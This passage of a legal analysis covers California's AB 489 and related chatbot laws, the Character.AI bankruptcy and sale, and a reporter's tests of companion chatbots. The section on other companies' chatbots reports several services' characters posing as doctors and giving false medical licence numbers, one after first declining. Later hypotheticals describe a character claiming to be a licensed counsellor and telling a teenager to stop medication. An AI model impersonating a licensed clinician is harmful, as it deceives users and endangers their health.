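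Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which allowed it to keep operating while it looked for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court asking for consumer protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists California and Pennsylvania among them. According to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an account of the filing by the small news site Bot Mutiny, one of their conditions was that characters presenting themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys be removed. The states said their investigations had found possible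 violations involving chatbots posing as licensed professionals. They also said they had tried to settle terms with the company before it went bankrupt but "could not reach agreement".

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the standard contract for buyers, filed on 5 November, contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The contract also excluded investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a material adverse effect, the test for a serious problem on the seller's side. The court could still impose conditions when it approved a sale.

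On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the platform will keep running and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The buyer has promised to maintain the company's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention characters who pose as doctors. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale at the end of the month.

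Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments that are enforcing their regulatory powers and not collecting money. Pennsylvania's suit seems to qualify because the state wants only an injunction. The sale is probably the bigger difficulty, because an injunction against Character Technologies would have little effect once another company ran the platform. Pennsylvania might then have to add the new owner to the case or start again.

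The company says in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Such a sale can protect a buyer from the seller's old debts and liabilities, but it shouldn't protect the buyer from the consequences of its own later conduct. If "Emilie" claimed a California medical licence after the sale closed, AB 489 would apply directly to the new owner because it would be deploying the system.

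### Other companies' chatbots

Other companion chatbots have behaved like Character.AI's. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, written for the news organisation Spotlight PA, White (2026) repeated the state's approach with ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots he had found through articles and message boards. He chose a ready-made doctor or, where necessary, wrote a description of one, then presented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five services, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

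Some of the five results are more damning than others. Talkie already offered a character called "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested depression as a possible cause of the symptoms and gave its licence number as "12345". The Replika character first replied that it couldn't give advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A California board would have a much easier case against Talkie than against Replika, which could say that the user had asked for the pretence.

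Kindroid explained that when a user sets up a character as a physician and asks for a licence number, the model generates plausible text to match the role, just as it might invent a patient's history. This is an accurate account of how language models work, but it doesn't help Kindroid much under AB 489, which doesn't require that the company intended to deceive. Replika told White that it was not a medical triage service, and that it had "taken measures" in response to concerns raised by Pennsylvania's lawsuit. This is modest evidence that a suit against one company can change another's behaviour, although Replika didn't say what the measures were.

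ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tested under the same circumstances, did not claim to be licensed. One reporter's test can't establish that they never would, but it suggests that developers can prevent the most obvious violations without making a chatbot useless for health questions. That would be relevant to a judge deciding whether an injunction was practical.

### Private lawsuits

AB 489 gives injured people no express right to sue. It gives licensing boards jurisdiction over violations, and its clause preserving other remedies refers to those that boards and enforcement agencies already had. A user seeking compensation would have to bring another claim and use AB 489 to support it.

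Private individuals might be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law if the unlawful practice cost them money or property. They could seek an injunction or their money back, but not damages for an injury. Someone who used a free chatbot usually would not have a qualifying loss. A subscriber to Character.AI's premium plan, which cost $9.99 a month, would have a better argument but could not recover much.

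Negligence law is more useful to injured patients because California courts can presume that a defendant who violated a safety statute was negligent. The violation must have caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. A patient who stopped taking medication on the advice of a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist might meet these conditions. The patient would need to show that they would have ignored the same advice from a chatbot that made no such claim.

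Timing could also defeat a claim. Counsel Stack's *California § 4999.9* (2025) gives the section's effective date as 1 January 2026, and nothing in the text applies it to earlier conduct. Someone whose conversations with an AI system ended in 2025 can't rely on AB 489, even if they sued in 2026. If the conversations continued into 2026, a court would have to separate the later messages from the earlier ones.

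According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges in a California state court that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed getting care as a result and suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. As summarised, the allegation concerns ChatGPT's advice, not any claim to be a doctor. AB 489 would add little to his case unless ChatGPT also used a professional title or implied that a clinician was answering.

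Federal device law may fit that kind of harm better. Cooley argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could treat a chatbot as a medical device if its intended use includes diagnosing or treating disease. The agency can infer that use from the chatbot's design, its advertising and its responses to users, regardless of the company's disclaimer. Cooley notes that state attorneys general have done most of the enforcing so far, which it attributes to timing and limited resources at the FDA rather than any real gap in the agency's powers.

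## AB 489 among the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

AB 489 bars AI systems from claiming false credentials but does not otherwise regulate their conversations with users. SB 243, which California adopted two days later, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. Illinois and Nevada went further in 2025 and barred AI from providing therapy. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, in 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

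| | AB 489 | SB 243 | SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Operators of companion chatbots | Anyone who provides or facilitates psychotherapy, or advertises a companion chatbot as therapy |
| Main rule | No wording that claims a health licence or implies a licensed human is at work | Notice that the chatbot is AI, a suicide protocol, extra protection for minors, yearly reports | No offering of therapy by companion chatbot; a licensed professional must approve AI's clinical work |
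| Who enforces | Licensing boards | Injured users | Licensing boards |
| Penalty | Injunction, plus existing penalties for misusing some titles | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injunction, plus any existing remedy |

### SB 243 and companion chatbots

Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025. The law applies to companion chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, describes these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition has exceptions, but it depends on what the system can do, so a company can't avoid it by calling its characters entertainment. A symptom checker that forgets each user after one visit probably isn't a companion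 chatbot, though AB 489 would still apply if it were presented as a doctor.

Operators must have a protocol for detecting and responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Newsday (2025), platforms must also remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. For users the operator knows to be minors, this reminder must appear every three hours and suggest taking a break, according to DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

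DLA Piper also lists regular third-party audits among SB 243's requirements. The legislature's own summaries of the bill don't mention audits, and California passed a separate audit requirement for children's chatbots in 2026, so the firm was probably describing an earlier draft.

People who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue the operator for at least $1,000. The minimum helps users of free chatbots, who may struggle to put a dollar figure on an injury. AB 489 does not give users this right to sue.

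### One character under both laws

CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some* (2026) opens with a chatbot character called "Psychologist", which describes itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and answers anxious messages with reassurance. SB 243 has no rule about names, but "Psychologist" is a reserved title, so a board could start an AB 489 case based on the name alone, though the arguments about fiction would still apply.

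Suppose the creator renames the character "Therapist", a title that isn't reserved on its own, and a 15-year-old starts talking to it every night. In the first conversation, the character claims to be a licensed counsellor. That claim violates AB 489, even if the user also sees SB 243's reminder that the character is AI.

A week later the teenager writes that they want to die, and the character replies soothingly and changes the subject. AB 489 doesn't apply to that reply, but SB 243 does, because it requires the operator to have a protocol for such messages. If the operator had none and the teenager came to harm, the family could sue.

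Now suppose the character has admitted to being unlicensed software, but tells the teenager that they have bipolar disorder and should stop taking their antidepressants. AB 489 doesn't apply, because the character doesn't claim a title or imply that a human clinician is involved. SB 243 doesn't apply either, unless the conversation involves suicide, self-harm or sexual content. A board would have to rely on the older ban on unlicensed practice.

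### The veto of AB 1064

A few hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to PYMNTS, it would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating. Newsday reported that companies would also have had to rule out sexual conversations.

Newsom wrote that he supported the aim but that restrictions this broad might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and judge what it produces, and that the state can't prepare them by keeping them away from it. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces his message in a committee analysis.

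The technology industry had fought the bill hard. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported that TechNet, a trade group, ran social media ads urging the public to ask for a veto. Critics also complained that the bill would have required factually accurate answers, forcing companies and regulators to decide what was factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

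Newsom's worry was reasonable. A language model can produce almost anything if a user pushes hard enough, so a cautious lawyer would hesitate to certify that a harmful reply wasn't foreseeable. The bill's defenders could answer that a company that can't rule out its chatbot encouraging self-harm shouldn't offer it to children. This disagreement over who should bear the risk didn't arise with AB 489, because a company could comply by removing false credentials and still keep all its users, including minors.

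The medical profession was also comfortable with AB 489. The president of the California Medical Association, one of the bill's sponsors, praised it for "allowing AI to enhance health care" while protecting patients' trust (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2025). The association opposed the next bill, which restricted the tools themselves.

### SB 903: the attempt to ban AI psychotherapy

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026 and modelled it on the Illinois law of August 2025. The bill originally let the Department of Consumer Affairs impose civil penalties, of up to $10,000 per violation according to Padilla's office. Amendments in April removed the penalties and left enforcement to the licensing boards, which could seek injunctions as they can under AB 489.

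GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) gives the final text, which prohibited anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including by claiming that the chatbot "is a therapist or provides therapy". The ban would have covered the character called "Therapist" even if the character disclosed that it was AI and never mentioned a licence.

The bill also set rules for AI in psychotherapy. Unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the work, AI couldn't make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently someone needed care. Therapeutic conversations with patients required the same review and approval, unless the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complied with federal health privacy law. Therapists could use AI for scheduling, billing and notes,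 but needed the patient's consent to record or transcribe a session.

Even this ban excluded general wellness guidance, peer support and religious counselling. A company that renamed its "AI therapist" a "wellness companion" could reasonably have argued that it no longer purported to offer psychotherapy, regardless of what its users talked about.

#### The case that AB 489 left a gap

The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) said in April that chatbots were still claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists, and that concerns remained "despite recent legislation". Taken alone, this supports enforcing AB 489, which had taken effect less than four months earlier.

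The sponsors argued more convincingly that software sold as a therapist lacks clinical training and accountability and can't reliably recognise a crisis. The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists told the Assembly committee that companies were advertising "AI Therapists", and named Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and Abby. Honest labelling doesn't fix the problems the sponsors described. AB 489 does little about a product sold openly as an AI therapist, because such a product doesn't deceive anyone about being human and might not claim a reserved title.

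A ban could also take away chatbots that help people. Their list includes Therabot, apparently the Dartmouth chatbot that did well in the 210-person trial. The Assembly committee cited a study of 70 college students in which those who used Woebot, another therapy chatbot, for two weeks had significantly lower depression and anxiety. It also reported, citing a blog post, that such chatbots have roughly half the effect of conventional cognitive behavioural therapy. That makes them a poor substitute for a therapist, but they could be very useful to someone who can't get one. According to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

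The committee thought the benefits applied mostly to people with low to moderate difficulties, and it worried more about adolescents and people in acute distress. It cited a survey in which over 90% of the psychiatrists and counsellors who responded feared that companion chatbots would deepen social withdrawal, delusions or self-harm among people in crisis. The survey measures professional opinion, and some respondents compete with the chatbots, but they also treat these patients.

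Nobody had evidence of a ban's practical effects. The Medical Board of California asked for any studies of the Illinois law but doubted that enough time had passed to assess it.

#### The case against the bill

In a joint letter, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that SB 903's central ban was duplicative, because existing licensing law already prohibited psychotherapy delivered by AI, and that it might have unintended effects. The medical association had sponsored AB 489, which was open to much the same objection. The association's real objection to SB 903 seems to have been the letter's practical one, that the bill would restrict AI tools for screening patients and directing them to the right care.

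Teladoc Health, a telehealth company, pointed out that SB 903 conflicted with Padilla's earlier law, SB 243, which requires chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts. SB 903 would have stopped AI from detecting emotions or mental states. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, said clinicians would lose useful tools for checking on patients between sessions. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to limits on training AI with psychotherapy data.

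Padilla's amendments addressed much of this. The final bill allowed AI to schedule appointments and to score standard questionnaires for a professional to review. The data clause prohibited only uses that were "inconsistent with any applicable law", which added very little to existing law. The Food and Drug Administration exception partly met ATA Action's complaint, but qualifying for it was demanding. Woebot's consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people, shut down in 2025, partly because of the agency's authorisation requirements.

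Teladoc's objection was harder to resolve. The final text let AI recommend a licensed professional to someone who had expressed serious mental health concerns, but it still required professional approval before AI could detect a patient's mental state in connection with therapy. A suicide alert is no use if it has to wait for approval. A court could have reconciled the two laws, but a company would have had to guess how the court would do so.

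In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which would have enforced much of the bill, still listed its position on the July version as "support if amended".

#### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 903 74–1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate gave final approval 40–0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Padilla's press release gives the Assembly vote as 71–4, which doesn't match the roll call. Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Both votes were far above the two-thirds needed to override him, but overrides are rare in California.

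LegiScan's history of SB 903 records the veto but not Newsom's reasons, so attributing it to any one of the opponents' objections would be a guess. His explanation for vetoing AB 1064 doesn't easily apply to SB 903, which concerned psychotherapy for people of any age and left general-purpose chatbots largely alone. On the day he vetoed SB 903, he accepted a different limit on clinical AI by signing AB 1979, which stops clinics from handing licensed work over to AI.

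### AB 1979: medical privacy and clinical judgement

Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 489, also wrote AB 1979. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invited users to upload their medical records. Bonta said in a statement that AB 489 would stop chatbots from pretending to hold a medical licence but that the state still had to deal with privacy (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2026). AB 489 has no privacy rules, so it would not stop a company from selling what users told its chatbot, even if the chatbot described itself honestly.

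AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It brings "health care chatbots" under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, California's medical privacy statute, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). A health care chatbot is one that uses generative AI to give human-like responses, that its company markets as supporting health services, and that uses a consumer's health information for that purpose. The user can provide this information, or the chatbot can infer it.

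If a company offers such a chatbot to help people manage their health information or to diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition, it must meet the same confidentiality standards as a doctor's office. With certain exceptions, it may not share or sell medical information, or use it for marketing, unless necessary for the patient's care. A violation that causes economic loss or personal injury can be a misdemeanour.

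The law does this by deeming the company a "provider of health care", but only under the privacy statute. The company gains no licence and can't use the phrase as a defence under AB 489.

ChatGPT Health looks like a clear case for the new rules, but the "Psychologist" character does not, because entertainment platforms don't usually market their characters as health services. A teenager may tell that character far more than they would type into a symptom checker, yet AB 1979 would probably not protect them. AB 1979 is narrower in this respect than AB 489, which applies to the words a system uses, however the company markets it.

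The other half of AB 1979 applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. They must take reasonable steps to let licensed professionals exercise their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to carry out on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in carrying one out. The president of the California Nurses Association said that employers wanted "machines to overrule us", according to National Nurses United.

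These provisions would stop a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot. They don't apply to technology companies that run no clinic and offer an AI therapist directly to the public, which were the main target of SB 903. The bill was more divisive than AB 489, which nobody had voted against; the Assembly's final vote on it was 66–10.

### The children's laws of September 2026

In his AB 1064 veto message, Newsom had promised to work on a children's bill that built on SB 243. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child safety audits of the companies that operate them. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. The firm found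 no comparable right to sue in the session's other AI and privacy bills.

An audit could find problems before anyone complains, which licensing boards and injured users are not well placed to do. But SB 1119 protects only minors, so an adult who believes a chatbot posing as a psychologist still depends on AB 489 and the older title rules.

Newsom signed two broader bills on the same day. AB 1709 restricts addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16 and creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission. AB 226 replaces California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act with stricter rules on children's data. Neither is specifically about chatbots or professional titles.

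### Other states and the federal government

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), an article in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the states that had bans by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" is a loose word for such laws, since SB 903 would presumably have made California the eighth state on the list even though it allowed cleared tools, professional use under supervision and general wellness advice.

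The federal government was moving towards lighter regulation. In late September, while Newsom was considering the last of the year's bills, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that WilmerHale describes as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. Neither a voluntary arrangement nor an executive order can repeal a state statute by itself. Congress could override state laws on AI, and the wording it chose would determine how much of AB 489 survived.

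AB 489 might be more vulnerable to federal preemption than the rules it extends. A federal statute that displaced state laws "regulating artificial intelligence" would plainly threaten AB 489, which was written for AI developers and deployers. It would be less likely to displace section 2054, the older rule on physicians' titles, which doesn't mention AI. If AB 489 were displaced, California's boards would have to argue that the older statutes are enough, as Pennsylvania is doing against Character Technologies.
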